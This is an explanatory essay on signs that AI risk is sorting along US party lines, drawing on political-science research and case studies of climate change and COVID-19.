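# Signs that AI risk is becoming a party issue in the United States

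## What does it mean for a risk to sort along party lines, and what counts as a sign of it?

AI risk is the danger of severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, for example from a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. American politicians also argue about AI's data centers, its effect on jobs, the political bias of chatbots and the safety of children who use them. These are separate disputes, and Republicans and Democrats can divide on one while agreeing on another. The two kinds of proposal that bear most directly on AI risk are frontier bills, which put safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, and preemption, which is federal action that blocks or overrides state AI laws.

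An issue sorts along party lines when a person's party comes to predict their position on it. Many American issues started out unsorted. O'Brian (2020), in *Racial Realignment and the Roots of Contemporary Polarization*, points out that in the 1950s, knowing someone's party did not help predict their views on gun control, abortion, civil rights or defense spending. Thirty or forty years later, it predicted all four well. AI policy also began without clear sides. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe 2017 to 2022 as a period of bipartisan openings, which they think have narrowed since. Sorting would matter for AI risk because once an issue has sorted, the fate of a safety law depends heavily on which party won the last election, and many voters hear an expert's warning as a message from one side.

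### Sorting and polarization

Polarization is the movement of opinion toward opposite extremes, though people also use the word loosely for any party conflict. It is distinct from sorting, and either can happen without the other. Fiorina shows this in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* with three ways an invented electorate of 300 people can change.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
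| Start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| Polarization alone | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
| Sorting alone | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives |

With polarization alone, no moderates remain, but 30 percent of each party still disagrees with the party's majority, and party predicts ideology no better than it did at the start. With sorting alone, there are still 100 liberals, 100 moderates and 100 conservatives, but every liberal is now a Democrat and every conservative is a Republican.

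Opinion on AI risk could become polarized without sorting by party. This would happen if half the country came to fear a catastrophe and the other half came to think the idea absurd, but both parties held the same mix of the two views. Opinion could also sort while staying mild, with the slightly worried in one party and the slightly unworried in the other. A pollster who looked only for strong feelings would miss this kind of sorting.

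Fiorina concludes from the research that the political class sorts first and the attentive public later, that people sort more the more active they are in politics, and that ordinary partisans remain far less sorted than politicians. Abortion is the usual example. Delegates to the parties' nominating conventions had begun to diverge on it before *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's 1973 decision for abortion rights. In the survey series that Fiorina uses, ordinary Republicans and Democrats began to diverge only after 1992.

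Legislators and voters also sort in different ways. Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, examined 176 House and Senate roll calls on abortion from 1973 to 1994 and found that the vast majority of legislators had voted the same way more than 90 percent of the time. At most a couple appeared to have switched sides. The parties moved apart mainly because members left and their successors held the party's emerging view. Adams suggests that this would require only a very small edge, perhaps one percentage point in the chance of winning, if it compounded over nearly 470 seats every two years. Voters do change, however. Levendusky (2009), in *The Microfoundations of Mass Polarization*, gives evidence that individual Democrats and Republicans convert, and Fiorina reports that they more often change their view to fit their party than change their party to fit their view.

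AI risk may sort along party lines in Congress faster than abortion did, because the change may not depend on new members replacing old ones. Most legislators had settled convictions about abortion, but probably few had any about frontier models five years ago. A member with no record to contradict can take the party's side at once.

### Leaders first, voters later

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand on an issue. In the best-known account of sorting, leaders take sides, activists and news media pass on the cue, and voters follow.

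Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, used the case of racial desegregation to work out how an issue comes to divide the parties. Party leaders move apart first, and voters then notice the difference. If voters care enough, the difference changes how warmly they feel toward each party, and their own views line up with their party loyalties only after that. Carmines and Stimson measured leaders' positions from roll-call votes in both houses of Congress between 1945 and 1980, and the later steps from election surveys. The Senate parties began to shift in 1959, after liberal Democrats replaced a number of liberal northern Republicans in the 1958 election. When interviewers asked voters in 1960 which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 22.7 percent named the Democrats, 21.3 percent named the Republicans,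 and 55.9 percent saw no difference. Voters' own alignment first changed notably in 1963.

Carmines and Stimson then tested the order statistically. They began with a baseline that predicted voters' alignment from its own past. Adding the Senate's party difference from four years earlier cut the unexplained variation by 11 percent, and also adding the House's from two years earlier brought the cut to 34 percent. Voters' feelings about the parties cut it by about 57 percent, and once those feelings were included, the votes in Congress added nothing. This is what one would expect if Congress moved voters only through what they saw and felt. But the test covers one issue over 36 years, with surveys every two years at best, and Carmines and Stimson expected the four-year lag before they fitted it because they knew the dates 1959 and 1963. I would be wary of applying the same number of years to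 AI, where the order of the changes is a more useful guide.

Leaders send out a great many cues, and voters ignore most of them. In the same work, Carmines and Stimson compare this process to natural selection and call its results "almost unknowable" in advance. They also think that sudden links between an issue and a party are fairly common and often fade as quickly as they formed. Signs can therefore show that sorting is under way, but they are much less useful for predicting which disputes will last.

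*The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) describes how a president's cue quickly changed opinion within his own party. In 1971, while a survey of political activists was under way, President Nixon announced wage and price controls, a sharp break with Republican policy. Support among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 percent almost overnight, while the general public moved by about 10 points over the following weeks. Democratic activists had already tended to favor controls, so the cue closed a gap between the parties, and a cue on AI risk could do the same.

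In Zaller's broader theory, public opinion depends on how much political news people take in and whether leaders agree. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, when leaders agree, support for their position rises with political information, and when they disagree, opinion splits further apart as information increases. The best evidence that political messages cause these patterns comes from the Vietnam War. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) recounts that between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more favorable to the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. The moderately informed were hearing the louder pro-war message, and the highly informed had also picked up a newer antiwar one. If liberals had simply been reasoning from shared values, it is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions.

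Party cues should work better when they are clear. Levendusky (2010), in *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters*, splits clarity into two parts, the distance between the parties and the unity within each. In the early 1970s both parties had many legislators on each side of abortion, so a loyal Democrat or Republican had no party line to adopt. Trends over time cannot prove that clarity matters, because leaders also change their arguments and emphasis as they move apart. Levendusky therefore ran an experiment in November 2007 with 1,763 partisans and five low-profile issues, including coastal drilling and the employment of air traffic controllers. Some participants saw members of Congress spread out in overlapping parties, while others saw them in two tight, separate clusters. The direction of the cue was the same in both versions.

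People who saw the separate clusters were four to five percent more likely to follow their party. The effect is small, but the treatment was deliberately weak. Levendusky also counted only "strongly" favoring or opposing as following the party, so the result partly reflects how strongly people held their views. The experiment is useful for AI risk because it used obscure issues, which imitates the moment when a new issue arrives and few people know where anyone stands.

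Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, followed the same people through four campaigns or bursts of media attention. Those who learned during that time where the parties or candidates stood often adopted their own side's position. *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study that found a similar shift during New Zealand's dispute over its flag, when 30.5 percent of National Party voters and 27.5 percent of Labour voters moved from their 2013 view toward their leader's.

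It is still uncertain how deeply party cues shape people's views. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, note that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have found that these cues affect opinion, but little was known about whether the effects outlast the survey. Zaller, drawing on Lenz's later work, adds that partisans who adopt their party's position give it little weight when they vote. A party difference in a poll on AI risk could therefore be real and still have little effect on how people vote.

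### The case that leaders follow

Zaller himself has retreated from part of the view that leaders shape public opinion. Politicians consider what voters might punish later when they choose their cues, so some of what looks like leading opinion is anticipating it. In 1963 President Kennedy told a journalist that the United States had no prospect of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not give the territory up to the Communists and then win re-election. Polls at the time did not show so firm a public commitment to staying, so Kennedy was acting on the opinion he expected to face later.

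Zaller also now gives a central role to interest groups and activists who care intensely about one policy. They work their way into the coalition that nominates a party's candidates, and the candidates then adopt their position. Feminists did this among Democrats on abortion, despite resistance from some union and civil rights leaders, and religious conservatives later did it among Republicans. Karol and Thurston's *From Personal to Partisan*, which studies abortion in the California State Assembly, argues that a legislator's personal background may count for less as parties develop links with interest groups.

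O'Brian goes further and traces the pattern to voters. People with conservative views on race also tended to hold conservative views on abortion, guns and the environment before the parties had taken positions on those issues. This was true even of people who did not know where the parties stood, so the pattern is hard to attribute to party cues. When the parties divided over civil rights in the 1960s, they took in voters who already held matching views on the other issues, and politicians had reason to cater to them. O'Brian's *Before Reagan* (2019) dates the link between opposition to abortion and conservative views on civil rights, Vietnam and feminism to 1970 at the latest.

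Adams draws the opposite conclusion from the abortion record. For most of the period from 1972 to 1994, Republican voters were slightly more pro-choice than Democratic voters, while Democrats in Congress were becoming more pro-choice. If members of Congress had been following their own party's voters, they would have moved the other way. This is a strong point against the idea that ordinary party voters led their politicians to change position, but a weaker one against O'Brian, whose argument concerns the voters a party was gaining. Adams's figures on that are mixed. In 1972 opponents of abortion favored the Republican presidential candidate by 19.4 points and supporters by 16.7, a small difference in the direction O'Brian describes. Four years later opponents were again the more Democratic group, by 22.6 points to 8.8.

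*Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) compared the social media posts of members of Congress with those of the public. It found that members were more likely to follow the public in choosing which subjects to discuss than to lead it, and that they responded most to their own supporters. But voters could push AI risk onto the agenda and still wait for a cue about which side to take.

The earliest signs would differ under each of these accounts, so someone who watched only Congress could miss them. If party leaders start the split, party platforms and votes in Congress should change before surveys do. If organized groups start it, their spending should change early. If voters start it, surveys would show attitudes to AI risk correlating with attitudes to, say, business regulation before either party had taken a position.

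### What makes a sign informative

A signpost is an event or measure, defined in advance, that is more likely if an issue is sorting than if it is not. The comparison matters more than how dramatic the event looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress votes on a frontier bill and the parties split. Say the chance of such a split is 0.8 if AI risk is sorting and 0.4 if it is not, and that an observer began with even odds. Bayes' rule gives the update:

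odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign if sorting ÷ chance of the sign if not)

odds after = 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) = 2

Odds of two to one are a probability of two in three, so a party-line vote should move the observer from 50 percent to about 67 percent. That is much less than most headlines about such a vote would imply. A vote without a party split has a 0.2 chance of happening if the risk is sorting along party lines and a 0.6 chance if it is not, so it lowers the odds to one to three and the probability to 25 percent.

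The result depends heavily on the 0.4, the chance of a party split if the issue has not sorted. If Congress splits by party on most things anyway, that chance might be 0.7, and the same vote would raise the probability of sorting to only 53 percent. If a split would be rare without sorting, at 0.1, the vote would raise it to 89 percent. A vote on a large spending package that includes an AI clause is therefore poor evidence, because the parties would have split over the package without the clause. Adams left out votes on compromises and procedural tactics where the pro-choice or pro-life side was unclear. Adams also left out votes on a rule about what family planning clinics could tell patients, because some firm opponents of abortion saw that as a question of free speech.

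A good sign also comes early. Many people care most about voters' opinions, but on desegregation and abortion those moved years after Congress did. A sign should be hard to fake, too. A politician risks nothing by issuing a press release, whereas an opponent can use a recorded vote in the next campaign, and a donor who has spent money on one party's candidates cannot spend it again. Survey respondents likewise risk nothing by their answers. Zaller reproduces two polls on the federal budget deficit. In 2007, under a Republican president, Democrats were more likely to call it an important problem, and in 2011, under a Democratic president, Republicans were. Either poll alone would have looked like sorting on the deficit.

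We can multiply the ratios of several signs only if, once we know whether the issue is sorting, one sign gives no further information about the others. Signs with a common cause break this condition. In the invented vote example, suppose that reporters quote opposed party leaders on AI risk whenever Congress holds a party-line vote on it and at no other time. The coverage then has the same chances as the vote, 0.8 if the issue is sorting and 0.4 if it is not. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance, that the issue is sorting. But anyone who knew about the vote already knew what the coverage would be, so the correct odds are still two to one. Multiplying the ratios of five signs linked in this way would give 32 to one, or 97 percent, from a single event.

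The general rule for combining two signs is to multiply the ratio for the vote by the ratio for the coverage *given that the vote has happened*. In the example, the second ratio is exactly 1.

Several signs of a party split can share a cause that has little to do with the issue itself. Adams acknowledges that House parties were becoming more cohesive on everything while they divided on abortion, so general party discipline could explain part of the abortion pattern. Similarly, a combative president or a close election could produce split votes, hostile quotations and survey gaps on AI all at once, without any lasting link between party and AI risk. It is safer to read each sign separately and give extra weight to those without an obvious shared cause.

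### The party gap, the readings and the thresholds

The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of Republicans and the share of Democrats who take the same side in a vote or survey:

party gap = | % of Republicans on one side − % of Democrats on that side |

If 90 percent of voting Republicans and 30 percent of voting Democrats support a bill, the party gap is 60 points. Adams used the same kind of measure on abortion, and by 1994 the gap in Congress was 65 points. The gap grows with sorting but not with polarization alone. In Fiorina's invented electorate, the gap between the parties' shares of liberals starts at 40 points, stays at 40 after polarization alone, and rises to 100 after sorting alone.

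The formula doesn't show which party is on which side, so the direction of the gap also needs recording, because two gaps in opposite directions are not evidence of a settled divide. The formula also leaves out independents. According to Fiorina, as many as 40 percent of the electorate claim not to be partisan, so a wide party gap can overstate how divided the country is.

At a given date, each signpost reads *sorted* if the evidence meets the whole threshold, *partly sorted* if it meets a defined part of the threshold, and *not sorted* otherwise. A signpost also reads *not sorted* when Congress has held no suitable vote or no pollster has repeated a question, but this is weaker evidence against sorting than a vote with members of both parties on each side.

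| Sign | Sorted | Partly sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Opposed positions on AI risk in both national platforms or from both presidential nominees | A clear position from one party only |
| Votes | A party gap of 50 points or more on two successive stand-alone bills | One such bill, or two successive gaps of 25 to 49 points in the same direction |
| Money | Rival networks that each give 75% or more of their supportive spending to opposite parties | One network past 75%, with no rival past it on the other side |
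| News | Party politicians regularly present in AI-risk stories, with opposed messages | Politicians regularly present without opposed messages, or opposed messages only now and then |
| Voters | A party gap of 20 points or more on the same question in two successive surveys | One such survey, or two successive gaps of 10 to 19 points in the same direction |

These cut-offs are judgment calls, and a reasonable person could put the voting threshold at 40 or 60 points instead of 50. A 50-point gap appears when three quarters of one party vote for a measure and three quarters of the other vote against it, which leaves dissenters on both sides but little doubt about the party line. The threshold for voters is lower, at 20 points, because ordinary partisans sort less than lawmakers do. A gap of that size appears when 60 percent of one party and 40 percent of the other hold a view. Both thresholds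 must be met more than once because of cases like the deficit polls.

Ownership means that the public associates an issue, or one position on it, with one party. A new issue can acquire an owner by association with older ones. Jacobson and her colleagues argue that the openings for bipartisan agreement on AI narrowed as it became attached to fields that the parties already owned, which is one of four triggers they identify. Party platforms and presidential nominees are a demanding test of ownership, but a slow one, because both come only every four years. One party may also move well before the other, in which case the issue counts as partly sorted. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, find marked asymmetries of this kind and argue that partisans have sorted by whole domains of policy more than issue by issue.

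The money threshold counts only spending in support of candidates, because an attack on one candidate in a primary may help another from the same party. Much of this money passes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The threshold also requires rival networks that favor opposite parties. A single network that backs mostly Republicans may only be backing whoever holds power, but that explanation fits two opposing networks much less well. The news threshold is the loosest of the five because "regularly" doesn't specify a number, so a reading based on it deserves the least confidence.

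## In what order did the signs appear when climate change sorted by party?

Republicans and Democrats responded similarly when climate change first drew political attention, according to Egan and Mullin's *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (2023). By 2012 the parties disagreed in their platforms, in Congress and in the polls. The signs did not appear in the order that Carmines and Stimson found for desegregation, where votes in Congress shifted years before public opinion did.

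### Platforms and nominees

In August 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to answer the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect" and to call a global conference on the environment in his first year. Democrats became more closely associated with the issue in 1992, when Bill Clinton chose Al Gore, who had just published a book on the environment, as his running mate. In December 1997 the Clinton administration helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries. It signed the treaty in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate for approval.

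For years Republicans had no settled opposing position. George W. Bush promised during the 2000 campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, then dropped the promise in March 2001 and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. The party's 2004 platform still committed it to addressing climate change, according to Grist's *Surprise! The GOP's climate position tracks closely with oil industry donations*. In its 2008 platform, the party accepted that humans play a role in warming. The 2012 platform mentioned climate only to mock President Obama for treating it as a security threat.

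Judged by platforms alone, then, ownership counts as *sorted* only in 2012. Nominees are a more erratic sign. In 2003 President Bush opposed a bill to cap emissions and Senator John Kerry voted for it, so the 2004 nominees were already on opposite sides of the main policy question. In 2008 the Republicans nominated John McCain, who had co-written that bill, and his opponent, Barack Obama, also wanted a cap. An observer who relied on nominees would have called the issue sorted in 2004 and unsorted in 2008, although the parties in Congress and in the polls were moving apart throughout. Any sign that depends on one person has this weakness, since McCain's position was more his own than his party's.

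### Three votes in Congress

The Senate and the House held three well-known votes on climate between 1997 and 2009. The counts come from the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997), the American Institute of Physics' *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003), and ProPublica's *House Vote 477*.

| Measure | Republicans, yes–no | Democrats, yes–no | Party gap |
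|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd-Hagel resolution, Senate, July 1997 | 54–0 | 41–0 | 0 points |
| McCain-Lieberman, Senate, October 2003 | 6–45 | 36–10 | 66.5 points |
| Waxman-Markey, House, June 2009 | 8–168 | 211–44 | 78.2 points |

Of the senators who voted on McCain-Lieberman, for example, 11.8 percent of Republicans and 78.3 percent of Democrats were in favor, as was the one independent, James Jeffords.

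The second and third measures would have forced companies to act. McCain-Lieberman would have cut emissions to their 2000 level by 2010, and AIP's *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003) describes it as the first climate legislation on which the Senate had voted. Voteview's *108th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* (2003) explains that power generators, refiners and other large sources would have had to give the government one allowance for every metric ton of greenhouse gas, and could have traded allowances. The bill's sponsors expected to lose and had said that more than 40 votes would count as a success, and they got 43. Waxman-Markey went further and would have cut emissions from 2005 levels by 17 percent by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. It passed the House by seven votes, but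 the Senate did not take up a companion bill that year.

By the thresholds set out earlier, votes on climate were *partly sorted* in 2003 and *sorted* in 2009. This leaves out two Senate votes in between, because the 2005 vote was on an amendment to a large energy bill and the 2008 vote was procedural.

### Why the Senate was unanimous in 1997

Byrd-Hagel was a non-binding resolution about a treaty that did not yet exist. It stated that the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for developed countries without also scheduling new commitments for developing countries over the same period. Senators were not voting on whether warming was dangerous or whether American companies should have to cut their emissions, so the vote does not show that they agreed about climate change.

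Senators who wanted a treaty could support the resolution as a demand for a better one that included China and India, while those who wanted no treaty could support it because negotiators were unlikely to meet its conditions. Jim Inhofe, later the Senate's best-known climate skeptic, and Barbara Boxer, later a leading advocate of emission limits, both voted yes. The treaty agreed in Kyoto five months later didn't meet the conditions because it set no new limits for developing countries, which is a large part of why Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

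Replacement of members, the main cause that Adams found on abortion, explains very little of the later division in the Senate. Sixty-seven senators voted on both Byrd-Hagel in 1997 and McCain-Lieberman in 2003, and all of them voted yes on Byrd-Hagel. In 2003 the Democrats among them voted 24 to 7 for the cap and the Republicans voted 30 to 5 against it. Jeffords, who had left the Republican Party between the two votes, voted for it. The gap between the parties in this group was 63 percentage points, almost as large as in the full Senate. Some senators may have changed their minds, but the simpler explanation is that the 1997 resolution did not address the disputed question.

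The 95–0 vote was therefore weak evidence about whether the parties would divide over climate change. A unanimous yes was likely if they agreed about it, and nearly as likely if they were about to divide.

### The party split that was already there

Republicans and Democrats were dividing over the environment in general long before 2003. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress by how often they take its side. In the 1970s, the average Republican scored between 30 and 40 out of 100 and the average Democrat mostly between 50 and 60, according to the sociologist Riley Dunlap's analysis in InsideClimate News' *Fossil Fuel Money to GOP Grows, and So Does Climate Divide*. By 2016, the Republican average was in single digits and the Democratic average was about 90. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* finds that party has played a continuously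 growing role in determining these scores since the late 1970s.

*Another avenue of action* (Ard, Garcia and Kelly, 2017) used the same scores for 304 House votes from 1990 to 2010. Republicans took the environmental side 20 percent of the time and Democrats 77 percent, a gap of 57 points. The scores are not a neutral sample, because the League picks the votes it considers most important and counts an absence as a vote against the environment. Still, given a usual gap of that size, someone who knew nothing about climate politics could have guessed that the first bill to impose limits on industry would split the parties. The 66.5-point gap of 2003 is therefore better evidence that climate had become an ordinary environmental issue, with the usual party division, than that the parties had a specific quarrel about climate. This is close to how Jacobson and her colleagues think new issues become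 associated with a party.

Local industry explains some of the exceptions. The ten Democrats who voted against McCain-Lieberman included Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, and Carl Levin of Michigan, home of the car industry. *Who Governs Climate Change?* compares business locations with the Waxman-Markey vote and finds that support was lower in districts with more carbon-intensive firms and higher in those with more clean-technology firms. Conservative members responded more strongly to local business than other members.

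### Oil and gas money

The oil and gas industry already favored Republicans before Congress voted on any climate bill, and it later favored them far more. The earliest figures come from E&E News and Skeptical Science's *The fossil fuel industry spent $219 million*, and the 2002 figure comes from the Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, Gas Industry Accounts for 2% of Political Giving*.

| Election cycle | Republican share | Source |
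|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 67% | E&E News |
| 1992 | 66% | Skeptical Science |
| 2000 | 60% | InsideClimate News |
| 2002 | about 80% | Oil & Gas Journal |
| 2012 | 88% | E&E News |
| 2016, to June | 91% | InsideClimate News |

The figure for 2000 looks wrong, because it would mean that the industry moved slightly toward Democrats during the 1990s and then jumped 20 points toward Republicans in two years. Quartz's *Oil firms do better under Democrats* gives the earlier ratio as two to one or four to one, neither of which fits a 60–40 split. The outlets also do not all count the same kinds of donation, so differences of a few points mean little. The remaining figures show that the industry's giving passed the 75 percent threshold between 1992 and 2002, at least a year before McCain-Lieberman. The reading is only *partly sorted*, because these figures cover one industry and show no rival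 network on the Democratic side.

Ard and colleagues found that each additional $10,000 from industries that had organized against environmental regulation was associated with lower odds that a House member would take the environmental side, even after they controlled for the member's background, the district, the period and polarization in Congress. The results were very similar when they analyzed only the 23 measures with climate change or global warming in the title. But this pattern would appear whether the money pulled Republicans away from climate policy or went to politicians who already opposed it.

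Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, tested whether donations influence votes or votes attract donations. For 14 pairs of consecutive election cycles between 1990 and 2018, they used the votes and donations of members of Congress in the first cycle to predict both in the second. In 13 of the 14 pairs, members who voted against the environment more often later received significantly more oil and gas money. On average, an environmental voting score 10 points lower predicted an extra $1,700 in the next cycle. Donations predicted later votes in only two of the pairs, and the effects were small. In the stronger case, $10,000 received in 2004 predicted voting against the environment an additional 1 percent of the time in 2006.

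This method can only include members who stayed in office, so it would miss money that helped elect new opponents of climate policy or deterred a challenger. It would also miss part of what happened to Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who supported a price on carbon. Donations to him dried up, and a Tea Party challenger unseated him in 2010. Other Republicans could learn from his defeat even if no donor changed what it gave them. Even so, the results suggest that donations partly reflect how members have already voted. If so, counting money and votes as independent signs would overstate the evidence.

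### Voters

Dunlap, who has long studied this divide with the sociologist Aaron McCright, used Gallup's regular polls on global warming to track voters' views. The party gap on whether human activities cause changes in the Earth's temperature was 17 points in 2001, 32 in 2008 and 41 in 2016, according to InsideClimate News. But the article also puts the 2016 shares at 82 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans, a gap of only 35 points, so at least one of the 2016 numbers must be wrong. The gap grew between 2008 and 2016 on either figure, but the increase may have been 3 points rather than 9.

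If the gap grew at a steady rate between 2001 and 2008, it passed 20 points in about 2002 or 2003. Opinion rarely moves so evenly, so the true date could be several years later. But the gap was well over 20 points by 2008, so voters had probably reached *sorted* before the House voted on Waxman-Markey. The gap was already most of the way to 20 points in 2001, when the Senate had never voted on a climate bill, so voters at that time could not have been reacting to roll calls on climate legislation.

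They could have been reacting to what politicians said. Speeches in Congress are one way to track what leaders said during the six years without a major vote. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analyzed floor speeches on climate from 1996 to 2015, counting how often each party spoke about it and using a statistical model to group the words each party used. It found that Congress's attention to climate responded to news stories and outside events, so leaders' messages were partly a response to the news as well as a source of it.

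### Party cues in climate news

Climate coverage in 11 American newspapers mentioned scientists more than politicians during the 1980s and 1990s, but this changed in the 2000s, according to the Center for Political Studies' *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax*.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, asked how this kind of change affected opinion. They combined nearly 200 polls into two measures of climate skepticism, one quarterly (2001 to 2014) and one annual (1986 to 2014). They used automated analysis of news content to build matching measures of possible influences on opinion, including cues from each party's leaders. They then tested which of these were associated with changes in skepticism over time.

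Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in public skepticism about climate change, including among Republican voters. Merkley and Stecula call this a backlash. On their account, Democratic politicians first took up climate change in the news, Republican voters came to see it as the other side's cause, and their skepticism grew. This differs from Nixon's wage and price controls, where Republicans moved toward their own president. A backlash also means voters can begin to sort by party while one party's leaders are still divided or silent. That fits the late 1990s, when the Clinton administration had a treaty to promote and Republicans had no agreed position on the science.

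To test for causation, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Such an experiment can show that a cue changes people's answers that day, but not that the change lasts. The polling data are limited because the detailed quarterly measure begins in 2001, when the party gap was already 17 points. The evidence for when the division began therefore comes from the annual measure, which has at most 15 data points before 2001.

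Tesler reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two subjects on which scientists agree. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) reports that conservatives' exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. A general distrust of science would not easily explain this difference. Tesler's result is compatible with Dunlap's finding that the party gap on climate was equally wide at every level of education, because years of schooling are a poor measure of how closely someone follows politics.

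### The case for organized doubt

Another explanation is that industry and conservative think tanks acted first. *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism*, a literature review, traces organized denial to conservative groups and the energy industry in the mid-20th century. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) also describes well-funded campaigns to cast doubt on climate science.

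There is good evidence that these campaigns existed and started early. Ard and colleagues summarize several studies of what the campaigns produced. One examined 141 books skeptical of environmental problems and linked roughly 90 percent to conservative think tanks. McCright and Dunlap studied think-tank material from 1990 to 1997 and concluded that it was meant to make climate change seem like no problem at all. Another study found a dismissive account of climate concerns in 203 conservative opinion articles from 2007 to 2010.

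These counts show what the campaigns supplied, but reveal much less about who believed it. If the material had persuaded the public directly, one might expect doubt to have risen among Democrats who came across it too. Defenders of that explanation can fairly answer that conservative think tanks wrote for conservatives. George Marshall, replying to an essay by Merkley and Stecula in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, argues that attitudes begin in human biases, take shape through experience and worldview, and grow stronger through group identity. On that view, a politician's cue is only one influence among many.

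Timing also makes the two explanations hard to separate. Democrats talked most about climate when they had a treaty or a bill to promote, which was also when industry had most reason to spend money against it. A rise in Democratic cues may therefore reflect a rise in the whole conflict. Organized doubt could also have worked through the parties, by giving Republican politicians arguments that they passed on to their voters. Research that Ard and colleagues cite points this way. Carmichael and Brulle (2017) analyzed 74 surveys from 2002 to 2013 and found that media coverage strongly predicted public opinion. They argued that cues from leaders largely produced that coverage.

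Cues from party leaders seem to explain when voters divided, and which voters moved, better than organized efforts to cast doubt on the science do. Think tanks had been producing skeptical material since at least 1990, but the widest gaps between the parties' voters came only after politicians had become prominent in the news. The think tanks' work better explains why Republican leaders had a case against the science ready when they wanted one.

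### The sequence in years

| Sign | Partly sorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 1990s, with the Democrats | 2004 by nominees, reversed in 2008; 2012 by platforms |
| Votes | 2003 | 2009 |
| Money | between 1992 and 2002 | not established from one industry |
| News | 2000s | uncertain, since counts of names do not record opposed messages |
| Voters | about 2002 | by about 2008 |

The Democrats' claim to the issue came first and was clear by Kyoto in 1997. By 2001, voters showed a 17-point party gap, and by 2002 oil and gas money had passed its threshold. The first split vote on a climate bill was in 2003. The Republican platform came last, in 2012, at least four years after the voters.

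Votes came late mainly because Congress did not vote on a climate bill until 2003. Congress held roll calls on desegregation throughout, so a change among leaders appeared in the record soon after it happened. The nearest equivalent for climate is the voting record on the environment as a whole, where the parties in Congress were already about 20 points apart in the 1970s. By that measure, leaders divided first, about 25 years before the 17-point gap among voters, but they divided over the environment, an older issue that climate change later became part of.

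## What did the same signs show for COVID-19, nuclear power, modified food and net neutrality?

The signs can appear in the order they did for climate change, but that order varied in four other disputes. Republicans and Democrats divided over COVID-19 within weeks of its arrival. They wrote opposing platforms on nuclear power in 1980 but voted together on it in 2024. They hardly divided over whether genetically modified food is dangerous, although many Americans think it is. Officials divided sharply over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, but voters mostly did not.

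### COVID-19

Politicians' messages about COVID-19 were the first sign to show a party split. Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, collected 30,887 tweets about the disease that members of Congress sent between January 17 and March 31, 2020, 19,803 from Democrats and 11,084 from Republicans. They trained a statistical model to guess the sender's party from each tweet's text and date, and took more accurate guesses to mean that the parties' messages were further apart. The parties were easiest to tell apart in mid-February, about four weeks after the first confirmed American case, and their messages still differed in March. Democrats put more emphasis on public health and workers, and Republicans on China and businesses.

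The parties can use different words without taking opposite positions. A model could probably predict party better than chance from tweets about highways, because the parties have different favorite subjects. But that kind of difference would stay roughly constant, whereas the one Green and colleagues measured changed within ten weeks. In *Meaningful messaging*, Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021) also found clear party differences in the tone of members' messages about the pandemic.

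*A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined tweets by Canadian members of Parliament from January 1 to March 28, 2020, including 1,260 about COVID-19 that the researchers coded by hand. Members of all three national parties stressed distancing and hygiene about equally, and nobody in any party suggested that the concern was exaggerated. The comparison with Congress is loose, because the Canadian study coded content while the congressional study measured how distinctive the wording was. Still, the Canadian result makes the disease itself a less likely explanation for the American split.

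American voters had divided by party over COVID-19 by the middle of March. In a Pew Research Center survey of March 10 to 16, 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans called the outbreak a major threat to the health of the US population, a gap of 26 points. By July the shares were 85 and 46 percent, a gap of 39 points.

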